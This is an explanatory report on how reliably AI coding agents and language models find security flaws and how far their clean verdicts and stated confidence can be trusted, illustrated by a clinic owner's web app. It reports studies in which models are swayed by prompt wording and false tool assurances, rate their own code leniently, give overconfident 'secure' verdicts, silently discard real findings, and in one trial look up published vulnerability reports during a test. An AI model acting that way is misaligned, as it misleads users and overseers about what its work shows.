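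*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) made the same comparison with 265 known flaws in whole C, C++ and Java projects (a set unrelated to the 265 code changes above). Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 192 of them, or 72%. OpenAI's agent Codex, running GPT-5.4, found 165, or 62%. CodeQL, a static analyser with 48 rules chosen for these types of flaw, found 37, or 14%. Semgrep found 7 of the 215 flaws it could look for. The AI tools also found nearly everything the conventional tools did, so an agent is the better choice for an owner who can run only one tool.

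Several specialised tools that build a language model into a fixed procedure did far worse than the general agents. RepoAudit, one of these tools, found 2 of 110 flaws in C and C++ code using GPT-5.4, while Codex found 66 using the same model. Knowing which model a security product uses is therefore little help in predicting what share of flaws it will find.

The agents missed more flaws in large files. In one case, a function reserved memory but never released it on one path through the code. Both agents searched the project for the usual names of memory-reserving functions, but the project used its own function, in a file of more than 17,000 lines, and neither agent recognised it.

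People miss flaws too, but tests on known flaws are a poor way to measure how often. The developers of the projects that Yang and colleagues studied had accepted all 265 of the faulty changes, but the collection leaves out any flaw that a reviewer caught in time, so it can't be used to measure human recall. EVMbench has the opposite bias, because its list consists mainly of flaws that human auditors found in open competitions. Today's best agents find about three quarters of a set of flaws that got past the developers of some of the most closely examined software in the world. The clinic owner, who has no reviewer, gains a good deal from an audit like that.

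### Telling flawed code from repaired code

A model can achieve high recall by calling everything vulnerable. To rule this out, some researchers give a model both the flawed code and its repaired version. Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026) did this in *Calibration Without Comprehension*, using 417 pairs from the core of the Linux operating system. They report that the best of eight unmodified models was 52.1% accurate, where guessing would give 50%.

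The average includes models that err in opposite directions. On the older flaws in the collection, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 called 96% of the flawed samples vulnerable, but it recognised less than 5% of the repaired ones as safe. GPT-4.1-mini detected only 6% of the flawed samples and recognised 94% of the repaired ones as safe. Because GPT-4.1-mini passes flawed and repaired code equally often, a clean verdict from it would be worthless. At a base rate of 60%, the formula for the remaining risk still gives 60% after a clean verdict.

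The models in this test were small or old, and CodeLlama, which scored highest, has training data that end around 2022. The 52.1% therefore doesn't show how well current agents perform. In Yang and colleagues' test, the leading agents explained the specific cause of about three quarters of the flaws. They could not have done this by always giving the same answer.

But those agents also reported many findings when they reviewed the same changes with the flaw repaired. Grok 4.6 made only 4% fewer findings on the repaired changes than on the flawed ones, and Claude Opus 5.5 made 13% fewer. About three in four reviews of repaired changes included a finding in a file that had held the flaw. The judging model never ruled that the old flaw was still there, but its rulings don't show whether a finding wrongly described that flaw again or concerned something else.

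This allows a rough estimate of how much assurance an empty report gives. Across the eight models, 8% of the reviews of flawed changes were empty, as were at most about 25% of the reviews of repaired ones. If 60% of changes are flawed, a change that gets an empty report would still have at least about a 32% chance of being flawed. The estimate mixes strong and weak models and treats every repaired change as sound, which some may not be. Still, it shows that an empty report can leave considerable doubt even when such reports are fairly rare.

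### Whether the models had enough to go on

Models' poor results on pairs of code samples drew the usual objection that they were judging code in fragments. *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) examines whether models really do no better than guessing, or only seem to when a test withholds the surrounding code. It uses 2,000 pairs of flawed and repaired programs from 364 projects. A model gets full credit only if it calls the flawed version vulnerable and the repaired version safe, and the other three combinations count as different kinds of error.

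The objection is sound in principle, because some flaws cannot be detected from a single function. Zibaeirad and Vieira give an example in which a function looks correct until the reader opens another file and sees that a variable can hold only "yes" or "no" where the program needs a count. Yet the models they tested had nearly the same accuracy on samples that included several functions or files as on samples of a single function.

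Stronger agents find more flaws when they are given extra information. Li and colleagues repeated part of their test after telling the agents which functions in each project reserve and release memory. Codex then found 90% of 50 memory-management flaws, up from 68%, and Claude Code found 96%, up from 80%. This suggests that agents miss flaws more often because they don't know how a project works than because they can't reason about it.

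A non-expert can sometimes provide such information. The clinic owner can't name the functions that read the database, but can tell the AI that patients must see only their own records, staff may see everyone's, and the complaints are confidential. The code may not express any of this. This experiment did not test whether such plain-language facts raise recall as much as a list of functions does.

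### What happens when a tool reports less

Two studies indicate how many real flaws a tool can miss when it reports less. Yang and colleagues compared GPT-5.6 sol in OpenAI's general coding agent with the same model in Codex Security, which they ran as a scan of each change's source code. Recall, the share of known flaws found, was 55.8% with the general agent and 47.5% with Codex Security. The number of flawed changes with an empty report was 41 with the general agent and 72 with Codex Security. Codex Security reported nothing on most of the flaws that only the general agent found, and it cost about five times as much.

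Fewer findings might justify slightly lower recall for a team with many alerts to read, but for the clinic owner, the change means 27% of flawed code would get a clean result, up from 15%. By contrast, Anthropic's security harness (the program that gives a model its tools and directs its work) raised Claude Opus 5.5's recall by 7.7 points, at about ten times the cost, and found six flaws that none of the eight models had found on their own. But each of the six appeared in a report with more than a dozen findings, and a non-expert would have had to work out which ones mattered. The two comparisons also differ in prompts and budgets, so they reflect whole products and do not isolate the effect of a filter.

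IRIS, one of the specialised tools that Li and colleagues tested, uses a language model to filter its warnings. The model first marks where outside data enters a program and where it could do harm. A conventional analyser traces the routes between those points, and the model then discards the routes it classifies as harmless. When the researchers replaced GPT-4 with GPT-5.4, the number of warnings on the known-flaw projects fell from 801 to 443. Most of the warnings removed were false alarms, but the number of known flaws found also fell by almost a quarter, from 43 to 33 out of 105. Some of that loss may have occurred in the marking step, which uses the same model.

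A tool that gives fewer warnings can still find more real flaws. Li and colleagues also ran the tools on the latest versions of 24 open-source projects or parts of projects, where nobody knew in advance which flaws existed. Codex gave 44 warnings, of which 9 were false and 35 were real. Claude Code gave 131, of which 103 were false and 28 were real, although it had done better than Codex on the known flaws. One reason to doubt these counts is that Codex classified the warnings as real or false, including its own. The researchers checked 621 of its classifications, drawn from all the tools' warnings, and agreed with 94%.

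### Why recall on known flaws can mislead

Flaws that nobody has found may be harder to find than documented ones, in which case recall on a list of known flaws overstates the share of all flaws that an AI would find. *PROBE* (2026) gives some support to the idea that the flaws on such a list can differ from those an audit reports. It compares the output of ten leading models with 2,457 bugs that the maintainers of 20 projects went on to fix, and concludes that the models agree with one another but not with the maintainers. However, it covers bugs of every kind, not only security flaws, and maintainers may choose to fix the ones that users complain about.

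These tests can also understate an agent's ability. *SWE-Test* (2026) argues that an agent gets no credit for finding real flaws outside the list, and that its measured recall therefore does not show what share of all the program's flaws it found.

A comparison by the company Echo suggests that the total can be large. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Echo had Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 search three widely used open-source projects. After Echo removed duplicates and false alarms, 121 potential issues remained. All three models had found one of these, exactly two models had found each of another 20, and only one model had found each of the remaining 100. The ecologists' method for estimating unseen species, which Böhme applied to fuzzers, also works on these counts. For three samples, the usual minimum estimate is two thirds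 of 100² / (2 × 20), or about 167 further issues that all three models missed. This estimate is very rough, because the models don't sample at random and some of the 121 issues may not be real vulnerabilities. But it implies that the three models together may have found less than half of what models like them could find.

A model can also recognise a flaw without discovering it if its training data included the public report. *SWE-Test* cites an analysis of an older security benchmark in which about 14% of a leading model's solutions showed signs of such leakage. In Neef and colleagues' preliminary trials, some agents looked up the published vulnerability reports online until the researchers told them not to.

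Leakage seems to have had little effect in the recent tests. Yang and colleagues found no statistically clear difference between flaws fixed before a model's training data ended and flaws fixed afterwards. On CWE-bench, the agents' pass rates on the 100 published tasks and the 150 secret ones differed by an average of 2.7 percentage points. No model reported the flaw in Responsive Lightbox, although it had been public for longer than the other three flaws in the same study.

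The lists contain mistakes. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, reviewed some of the flaws in EVMbench and argues that four rated high severity were not exploitable. An agent that correctly ignored them would have lost points. OpenZeppelin competes with AI auditors, so it has a reason to look for such errors, but OpenAI itself acknowledges a related problem. When an agent reports something that the human auditors did not, the benchmark cannot reliably distinguish a new discovery from a false alarm. Using a model as the judge adds some error, though apparently not much. In Yang and colleagues' study, two different judging models agreed on 96.9% of the reports that contained findings.

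Some of these results are less certain than others because they rest on fewer flaws. With 265 flaws, a recall of 75% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. The 63% for Claude Opus 4.6 on the WordPress plugins comes from 60 audits, but these covered only four flaws. Claude found three of the four at least once. If the four are treated as a sample of all such flaws, that result is compatible with Claude finding anywhere from about 19% to 99% of them at least once.

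The most precise figures come from browsers, operating systems and other large programs written in C, C++, Rust or Java. Many of the flaws involve memory errors, which the usual languages for building websites largely prevent. None of these figures measures how often an agent notices that a rule in a hosted database lets one patient read another's record.

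## Tests that repeat or reword the same audit

An owner who doubts a clean verdict can ask the AI again or reword the request. To find out how much that helps, researchers repeat or reword the request while keeping the code the same. Any change in the verdict then comes from the AI or the wording.

### The same audit, run again

*Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, describes a test in which 50 models each audited 50 publicly known flaws ten times. The best model was expected to find 26.7 of the 50 flaws in a single pass. Repeating the scan with that model until it had at least an 80% chance of finding 45 or more cost $41. A mix of cheap models reached the same target for under $1.

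The researchers chose these flaws because models find them on some runs and miss them on others, which makes repetition look necessary and cheap. They left out flaws that models always find or never find. The 26.7 is therefore not a typical recall, and the $1 cost applies only to flaws that repeated runs can find.

A test by Snyk, a company that sells a static analyser, gives a different impression. For *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) had five configurations of Claude audit ten small JavaScript web apps, five times each, with the same prompt. They compared the reports with a reference list of 44 findings. In 158 cases a configuration matched a finding on the list at least once, and in 134 of those (85%) it did so in all five runs. The configurations also reported 161 findings that were not on the list. Only 22 of these (14%) appeared in all five runs, and 80 appeared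 in just one.

The reference list is the output of Snyk's own analyser, so it favours Snyk's product. Tal and colleagues acknowledge that the analyser's perfect score is circular, and that at least one of the extra findings was probably a real flaw the analyser had missed. In a to-do app, all 25 runs reported that part of a request could run as a database command. But in another app, all 25 runs reported the same type of flaw in a function that only printed the command instead of sending it to a database. An owner can't assume that a finding is real just because every run reports it.

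The same data show that repeating an audit can add little. Each of the five configurations had 44 listed findings to match, which made 220 chances in total. They matched 134 in every run, 24 in some runs and 62 in none, so repeating the audit helped only with the 24. On the to-do app, one configuration of Claude Opus 4.6 got the same score in all five runs and each time missed every flaw that could let a request reach files outside the intended folder.

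*The History Is the Detector* (2026) gives one reason for such consistent misses. Researchers scanned an old version of Pillow, a widely used image library, ten times. Each time, a fixed program picked out the same 8,115 suspicious places in the code and GPT-5 mini judged them. The ten runs produced 243 distinct findings, of which 56 appeared in every run and 55 in only one. On average, three runs produced 76% of the total and five produced 86%.

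Nobody confirmed that those 243 findings were real, but the researchers also knew of 21 flaws that Pillow's developers later patched. A typical run reported one of them, and the ten runs together reported four. The fixed program had passed only five of the 21 to the model, so no number of repeats could have found the other 16.

Several models together find more flaws than one model does. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) ran 24 combinations of model and agent software twice each on the code of a real web service whose flaws were not public. Together, these 48 audits found 265 confirmed security flaws (unrelated to the two earlier sets of 265). The best model, GLM-5.3, found 160 of them, or 60%, in its two runs. Depending on the model, an average run found 68% to 91% of the flaws that the same model found in two runs. Each of 38 flaws was found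 by only one model.

Together, the 48 audits still missed 65 confirmed problems in that code, counting ordinary bugs as well as security flaws.

### Why five clean verdicts are worth less than they seem

Suppose the clinic's site has one serious flaw, and the AI has a 50% chance of finding it in each run. If the runs are independent, the chance that five in a row miss it is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Five clean verdicts would then be strong evidence that the site has no such flaw.

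But the 50% is an average over many flaws, and the AI may find some of them nearly every time and others almost never. A Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution is a standard way to describe such a mix. The average chance of detection, *p*, is still 50%, but it is below 10% for about one flaw in five and above 90% for another one in five. The probability of five misses is the average of (1−*p*)⁵ over this distribution, which is about 25%.

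| Number of runs | All runs miss, if every flaw has a 50% chance | All runs miss, if the chance follows Beta(0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 38% |
| 3 | 13% | 31% |
| 5 | 3% | 25% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 18% |

The two columns start at the same value, so a test that runs each audit once gives the same result for both. They differ in later runs because the early runs catch the easy flaws, leaving mostly hard ones. If the first five runs miss a flaw, the sixth has only about an 8% chance of finding it.

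This example assumes that 60% of apps have exactly one serious flaw, the rest have none, and, for simplicity, the audit never raises a false alarm. One clean verdict lowers the owner's risk from 60% to 43%. Five clean verdicts lower it to about 4% if every flaw is equally easy to find, but only to 27% with the mixed flaws.

Nobody has measured which distribution fits apps like the clinic's. Snyk's results look more like the mixed case, since most findings were matched either always or never. *Silent Failures* reports that repeated trials differed more than they would if the chance of detection were fixed, even among flaws chosen because detection varied.

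Switching to another model helps when its weaknesses differ from the first model's, but models share many weaknesses. All eight models in Yang and colleagues' test missed the same 23 flaws. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 language models, largely on multiple-choice questions. On one set of tests, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made more similar errors, so two leading models from different companies may be less independent than they appear.

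### Estimating what two audits both missed

The overlap between two audits can give a rough estimate of how many flaws remain. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and later check how many animals in a second catch are marked. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a paper on computer-checked mathematics, traces the method's use in software inspection to Eick and colleagues, who treated the defects each inspector found as one catch.

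Suppose one audit of the clinic's site finds 12 flaws and another finds 10, with 8 in common. Together they find 14 different flaws. The second audit found 8 of the first audit's 12, which suggests it finds about two thirds of all flaws. If its 10 findings are two thirds of the total, the total is 15, and both audits missed one flaw. The general formula for the estimated total is *n*₁*n*₂/*m*, where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of flaws each audit found and *m* is the number both found. A version that corrects for small counts, (*n*₁+1)(*n*₂+1)/(*m*+1) − 1, gives 14.9 here.

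The comparison works only if both audits examine the same code. An owner who fixes every flaw from the first audit before running the second has no overlap to count. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a version of the comparison in which a review team finds flaws and leaves them in place so that the testers can find them again.

A larger problem is that the formula assumes every flaw is equally easy to find. Suppose the site has 20 flaws, and each audit has a 90% chance of finding each of ten easy ones and a 10% chance of finding each of ten hard ones. On average, each audit finds 10 flaws, and about 8.2 of them are the same, so the formula estimates a total of about 12. The two audits agree closely because both found mostly easy flaws, so the job looks almost finished when about eight flaws remain.

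Shared blind spots have the same effect. If neither audit opened the database rules, flaws in those rules don't change the estimate. Theodoro (2026) notes in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* that researchers have already applied capture–recapture to AI security audits, and lists the method's known weaknesses, including that calculating the total requires an assumption the data cannot test.

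False alarms raise the estimate because they lengthen the lists without adding much to the overlap. Counting one flaw twice because it was described in two ways has the same effect. A non-expert can't easily correct for either. The researchers who scanned Pillow applied a related method to their ten runs and estimated that the tool could report about 302 findings, compared with the 243 it had reported. They warn that 302 is not an estimate of Pillow's vulnerabilities, since their fixed program had already excluded most of the known ones.

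### How the request is worded

In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested whether the words around the code can change a model's verdict. They gave eight models the flawed and repaired versions of 435 C and C++ functions. In the neutral prompt, they asked the model to review the code and identify whether it was safe or vulnerable. In other prompts, they reworded this request or added a sentence about the code's author, the consequences of a mistake or an earlier scan.

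One comparison tested a choice of wording much like one the clinic owner makes without noticing. Some prompts asked the model to "verify that the code follows" secure coding guidelines, while others asked it to "identify potential violations of" them. GPT 5.2 flagged 83% of the flawed functions with the first wording and 94% with the second, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 76% and 92%. Claude's difference was larger on a separate set of flawed Java functions, where it flagged 53% and 80%.

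Prompts saying that correctly identifying safe code keeps development running smoothly and avoids delays from false alarms had the strongest effect. They lowered average recall across the eight models by about 25 points compared with the neutral prompt. A warning that a missed flaw could lead to a serious breach left average recall almost unchanged, possibly because a model looking for vulnerabilities already takes that risk into account.

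The table gives the share of flawed functions that each model flagged, followed by the share of repaired functions that it also flagged.

| Prompt | GPT 5.2: flawed / repaired | Claude Sonnet 4.6: flawed / repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 90% / 86% | 73% / 63% |
| Verify that the code follows the guidelines | 83% / 79% | 76% / 68% |
| Identify potential violations | 94% / 93% | 92% / 92% |
| Passing safe code avoids delays | 69% / 67% | 53% / 49% |
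| Missing a flaw can cause a breach | 91% / 89% | 67% / 67% |
| An earlier analysis marked it safe | 90% / 89% | 61% / 51% |
| An earlier analysis marked it vulnerable | 81% / 78% | 89% / 84% |
| A leading security engineer wrote it | 94% / 90% | 83% / 80% |
| A newly hired junior developer wrote it | 90% / 84% | 82% / 78% |

Claude flagged far fewer flawed functions when the prompt said that an earlier analysis had passed them. A softer statement, that the code had passed its security checks before it was added to the project, lowered Claude's recall by only about 2 points. GPT 5.2 did the opposite, flagging fewer functions when the prompt said that an analysis had marked them vulnerable. It also flagged slightly more when the author was an expert, while most of the other models flagged fewer.

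Claude's figures for the two supposed authors were nearly equal, but it flagged 12 flawed functions only when they were attributed to a junior developer, and 15 others only when they were attributed to the expert. An owner who mentions who built the site might therefore change the verdict without being able to predict how.

In every row, the share of repaired functions that a model flagged rose or fell with the share of flawed functions it flagged. Precision stayed near 0.5, the same as guessing when half the functions are flawed. According to Shahriar and colleagues, the wording changes how readily a model calls code vulnerable but not how well it can tell flawed code from sound code. In nine cases, GPT 5.2 passed a flawed function under the neutral prompt but flagged it when told that an expert had written it. Its explanation named the real flaw in only two of those cases.

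A clean verdict from these models therefore provides almost no assurance, whatever the prompt. At a base rate of 60%, the remaining risk after a clean verdict is between 48% and 60% for both models in every row of the table. Asking for violations produces fewer clean verdicts, but they are no more reliable than those from the neutral prompt.

The experiment used single functions without the surrounding project, allowed explanations of at most ten words and tested models that newer ones have since replaced. In the tests on known flaws, agents that read a whole project explained the specific cause of many flaws, so they may be harder to sway. However, the clinic's flaw requires reasoning about what a program does, and most of the added sentences affected detection of such flaws more than detection of flaws with an obvious pattern. Across the eight models, changing the author moved recall by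 about 17 points for the reasoning flaws and 9 for the others.

Instructions that contain useful information can help a model find more real flaws, as well as change how readily it flags code. Galea Curmi and Wilde compared a minimal request to look for vulnerabilities with a detailed prompt that listed types of flaw and explained how to avoid false alarms. With the detailed prompt, the average number of confirmed flaws per run rose from 80 to 86.5 for GPT-5.5, from 72.5 to 91.5 for the cheaper Composer-2.5 and from 30.5 to 71.5 for GLM-5.1. The share of reports that were false fell for GPT-5.5 and Composer-2.5 but doubled for GLM-5.1. Each average comes from only two runs, and one model's total could differ by a third between runs, so the gain for GPT-5.5 may be due to chance. Neef and colleagues saw little overall benefit from longer prompts, but they counted only one known flaw per plugin.

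### When another tool has already given its opinion

Many services combine an AI with a static analyser, so the AI often sees another tool's conclusions before reaching its own. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested whether the AI checks those conclusions. They built an analyser that writes notes about individual operations in a function, such as whether the code checks a number before using it to read from memory. They then gave models either true or false notes about the same operations. Some false notes claimed that a missing check existed (a false assurance), and others claimed that an existing check was missing (a false alarm). The tests covered eleven model configurations and 16,572 audits.

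True notes raised accuracy by only about 2 points in the two configurations that received all of them. False assurances did more harm. The model deepseek-chat recognised 75% of the flawed functions with true notes but 64% with false assurances, and the largest drop in any model was 19 points. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy. Deepseek-chat correctly cleared 79% of the repaired functions after a false alarm, compared with 67% after true notes.

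The models' answers suggest why. After a false alarm, a model usually went to the line in question, found the check and rejected the alarm. After a false assurance, it more often repeated the claim as fact. Deepseek-chat openly disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When the researchers asked it to check each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. Most of the difference therefore came from whether the model checked the claims, rather than whether it could recognise the errors.

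This qualifies Shahriar and colleagues' idea that context makes a model more or less willing to flag code. If that were its only effect, false alarms should mislead the model about as much as false assurances do. Liu and Gao found that the direction of the false claim matters when the model can check it against the code. The effect varied, however. Two models that called most functions vulnerable lost almost nothing to false assurances at first, but one of them lost 11 points on a later set of functions.

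Telling the model to treat assurances as unverified claims raised its recognition of flawed functions from 64% to 82% in the first trial, but only from 38% to 45% on new functions, a gain that could have been chance. Checking every claim in a separate step, then showing the model which ones the code contradicted, worked better. In a test whose hypotheses the researchers had fixed beforehand, this raised deepseek-chat's recognition rate on new functions from 54% to 66%. A second model's gain was half as large and not statistically significant.

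This experiment used artificial notes and isolated functions, but the clinic owner could easily give the AI a false assurance too. By asking "The database already has access rules, so is the site secure?", the owner would imply that someone has dealt with the part most likely to expose patients' records. The owner could instead ask the AI to "check whether the access rules let one patient read another's record", which doesn't imply that the rules work.

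### Models that review their own code

The owner will often ask the same AI that built the site to audit it. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) tested how well models recognise flaws in their own work. They asked models to write short pieces of code and used a mathematical solver to prove that some were vulnerable. They then asked the models for a security review of 89 vulnerable pieces, each reviewed by the model that had written it. The models recognised 70 of the 89 (79%) as vulnerable. GPT-4o recognised the smallest share, 12 of 18, and Mistral Large recognised all 17 of its own.

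So a model can often find a flaw that it has just introduced, and the owner has good reason to ask for a review. But the models are old, the code samples were much smaller than an app, and the authors founded the company behind the analyser they used. The models also reviewed only flawed code, so the 79% doesn't show how often they would have flagged sound code.

An AI's statement that it considered security while writing code is also weak evidence that the code is secure. *SecReason* (2026) tested working code from models whose written reasoning can be read. When that reasoning mentioned security, 5% to 61% of the code still failed a security test, depending on the model and the set of tasks.

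Models also tend to judge their own work leniently. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models rate the same action as safer and more correct when it is attributed to them than when it is not. The bias is strongest for work the model has just produced, as when the clinic owner asks about security at the end of the chat in which the AI built the site.

Opening a new chat is a precaution of uncertain benefit. Song planted 150 errors of various kinds in 30 pieces of AI-written code and text. Reviews by the same model scored 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the original session on a measure that combines recall and precision. The difference was not statistically significant.

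Adding a different model helped more. Together, a new-session review by the original model and a review by another model found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two new-session reviews by the original model found 42.7%. But two reviews by the strongest outside model did almost as well as the mixed pair, so some of the gain may come from that model's ability rather than from using a different model. A weaker outside model was no better than the original. Few of the errors were security flaws, and Song, the only author, could not verify the raw output of the same-model reviews.

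An agent that checks its own findings can also reject real ones. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's experiment, each model reviewed its own reports in a separate session. The models explicitly rejected 1,232 reports, and a later review judged 680 of these correct. Many of these 680 were duplicates of findings the models had kept. With duplicates removed, the models had kept 3,979 real problems and discarded 455, or about one in ten. An owner who saw only the filtered report would not know the models had found and dismissed those 455.

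### What happens when an owner asks "is it secure?"

None of these experiments tested that exact question. It is closer to "verify that the code follows" the guidelines than to "identify potential violations", since it invites the AI to confirm something. It often comes with reassuring details, such as the site having a login or the app builder's scan being green, or with a deadline, such as the clinic opening on Monday. Claude's results suggest that mentioning a green scan can lower the chance of finding a flaw, and most models' recall fell when the prompt stressed avoiding delays.

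A better request leaves those details out and states what must not happen. The owner could ask a capable model that did not build the site to look for any way one patient could read another's record, and to quote the rule or line of code behind each conclusion. This is likely to produce more findings, including false ones, and the owner will probably need a developer to sort them. If the AI finds nothing, it may still have missed the flaw for the same reason as before.

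Repeating the question can also mislead an owner who stops at the first reassuring answer. If the AI finds a flaw in half of its runs, such an owner has a 97% chance of being told within five attempts that the site is secure. The earlier warnings are then easy to dismiss as mistakes, especially if each one was worded differently. The owner should decide beforehand how many times to ask, keep every report, and have someone check any specific warning about patients' records, even if every other report was clean.

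## Measurements of whether stated confidence is earned

An owner who gets a clean verdict can ask the AI how sure it is. If it answers "95%", the number is useful only if verdicts given at 95% turn out right about 95% of the time. Researchers call this match "calibration" and measure it by collecting many verdicts, each with a stated confidence, and checking which were right.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

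The simplest method is to ask the model, after it gives its verdict, for the probability that the code is secure. This works with any chatbot, and it is the only method the clinic owner is likely to use. The model writes this number as text, like the rest of its answer.

Researchers can also score an answer by combining the probabilities the model gave to its words. A language model writes one small piece of text at a time and gives each possible next piece a probability. Some services don't release these probabilities, which also measure how predictable the wording was, and that may have little to do with whether the answer is true. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that training on human feedback may make word probabilities less well calibrated, and that a confidence figure the model states on request can be more reliable.

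A third method is to ask the model the same question many times and count the answers. If the model calls the site secure in 18 of 20 runs, its confidence is 90%. But a model that misses the same flaw in every run, as Claude often did in Snyk's test, would get a confidence of 100%. Finally, a researcher can have the model reason before it states its confidence, for instance by listing possible vulnerabilities.

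Most users get phrases such as "very likely" instead of a number. According to *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), models use such phrases differently from people, so a table of what people mean by them is only partly accurate for models.

### Four measures and a worked example

Suppose an AI calls 100 programs secure and experts later establish which verdicts were right. The numbers are invented.

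| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 45 | 15 | 75% |
| 75% | 40 | 24 | 16 | 60% |

The *expected calibration error* measures how far stated confidence is from the share of verdicts that are right, with zero being perfect. Researchers usually sort the verdicts into ten equal bands of confidence and find the difference between average confidence and the share right in each band, ignoring its sign. They then average the differences, weighting each band by the number of verdicts in it. Here the differences are 0.20 and 0.15, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.18.

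The *overconfidence gap* is average confidence minus overall accuracy. The AI was 87% confident on average and right 69% of the time, so the gap is 0.18, the same as the calibration error. The two match because the AI was too confident in both groups. If it had been too confident in one group and not confident enough in the other, the gap could have been zero even though the calibration error was not.

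The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. A right verdict at 95% adds only 0.05² = 0.0025 to the total, while a wrong one adds 0.95² = 0.9025. The score for all 100 verdicts is 0.24, and lower is better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the Brier score as its main measure because a model gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it actually assigns to being right. The calibration error also depends on how researchers draw the bands. If 50 verdicts at 95% and 50 at 75% were right 85% of the time in each group, ten bands would give an error of 0.10, but one wide band would give zero.

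The *False Trust rate* is the share of all verdicts in which the model was at least 80% confident that the program was secure but was wrong. Here it is 15 of 100, or 15%. The clinic owner, who has just been told "95%", instead needs the share of these confident "secure" verdicts that are wrong, which is 15 of 60, or 25%.

### Confidence in code the models had just written

*An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) reports the largest measurement of this kind for security. Three models wrote Python programs for 100 tasks, each designed to invite a particular type of flaw. Each model wrote 20 programs per task at each of six temperatures (a setting for how random the output is), which made 36,000 programs in total. In a separate request, each model then estimated the probability that its program was secure. The researchers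 tested whether each program worked and whether it withstood attacks.

| Model | Programs that were secure | Calibration error | False Trust rate | Confident verdicts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 14% | 0.46 | 34% | at least 71% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17% | 0.25 | 18% | at least 51% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 6% | 0.41 | 38% | at least 86% |

The last column is calculated from the others. Only 14% of GPT-4o-mini's programs were secure, so even if all the secure ones received a confident verdict, 34 of every 48 confident verdicts were wrong. The paper's discussion gives the chance of insecure code after a confident verdict from this model as about 33%, but that is the False Trust rate, which is a share of all programs, not just those that received a confident verdict.

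Adding the gap to the share of secure programs gives an average stated confidence of about 60% for GPT-4o-mini and between 40% and 50% for the other two models, which is far too high for code that was so rarely secure.

Word probabilities did much worse, with a calibration error of about 0.80 for both models that provided them. Fluent code gets a high score whether or not it is secure. Reasoning first raised GPT-4o-mini's error to 0.55 and Gemini's to 0.70 at the lowest temperature, but at higher temperatures GPT-4o-mini's error fell below 0.10. Chatbot users usually can't choose the temperature.

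Siddiq and colleagues then moved from single files to whole projects. Each model received the description of a known vulnerability and relevant parts of a real project, wrote a patch, and estimated whether the patch was secure. The False Trust rate was between 70% and 83%, compared with 9% to 17% on single files. Those single-file rates are lower than the ones in the table above, and Siddiq and colleagues do not explain why they report two sets, but the rise is large with either. GPT-4o-mini had assigned at least 80% confidence to nearly every one of its patches that failed.

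The researchers attribute part of the rise to connections between files, which make code harder to judge. However, the share of secure results was about the same as before, between 7% and 16%. The main change was that the models' average confidence rose to about 80% or more. The tasks may explain some of this, because a model that has just been given a description of a flaw and told to fix it may be more inclined to say that the result is secure.

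### How far those results apply to an audit

The experiment counted a program as insecure if it didn't work, even when the attack on it failed. Yet when the model was asked for a confidence figure, it was told to assume that the program worked. A model could therefore be right that a program had no vulnerability and still be marked wrong because of a missing import.

This mattered because between 46% and 86% of the programs failed the ordinary tests, depending on the model. Removing these programs reduced the calibration error from 0.46 to 0.29 for GPT-4o-mini, from 0.25 to 0.15 for Gemini and from 0.41 to 0.29 for Qwen. Broken code therefore accounts for about a third of the original error. In the project tests, a patch that didn't build also counted as insecure. Among patches that did build, the error was about 0.5 for all three models. The clinic's site already works, so the figures for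 working code are more relevant to it, and they still show considerable overconfidence.

The models were also judging code they had written minutes earlier, and models tend to rate their own code leniently. None audited a stranger's app or worked as an agent that could open more files to check a suspicion. All three are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The results are good evidence that a model's stated confidence can be badly wrong, but they don't show how wrong a current agent's figure would be for the clinic.

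A confidence figure that is well calibrated for one mix of apps can be wrong for another. In the invented counts for 1,000 apps, 40% had a serious flaw and the risk after a clean verdict was 16%, so an audit that reported "84% secure" with every clean verdict would be perfectly calibrated on those apps. If 90% of the apps had a serious flaw, and the audit kept the same recall and false positive rate, the risk after a clean verdict would be 71%. The audit would still report "84% secure", but only 29% of the apps it cleared would be free of serious flaws. Before relying on such a figure, the clinic owner would need to know whether the vendor had checked it on apps built the same way as the clinic's.

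### Calibrated and useless

One method in Siddiq and colleagues' experiment had a calibration error very close to zero. They took the 20 programs a model had written for one task at one temperature, counted how many passed the security tests, and used that share as the confidence for all 20. If 4 passed, each program got a confidence of 20%, which matched the share that passed, so the score was bound to look perfect.

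But the 4 secure programs have the same score as the 16 insecure ones, so someone with one of the 20 can't tell from the score whether it is secure. The calculation also uses the test results, which are what the user wanted to find out. A version for the clinic owner would have to count the AI's repeated opinions instead, and the AI can give the same wrong opinion every time.

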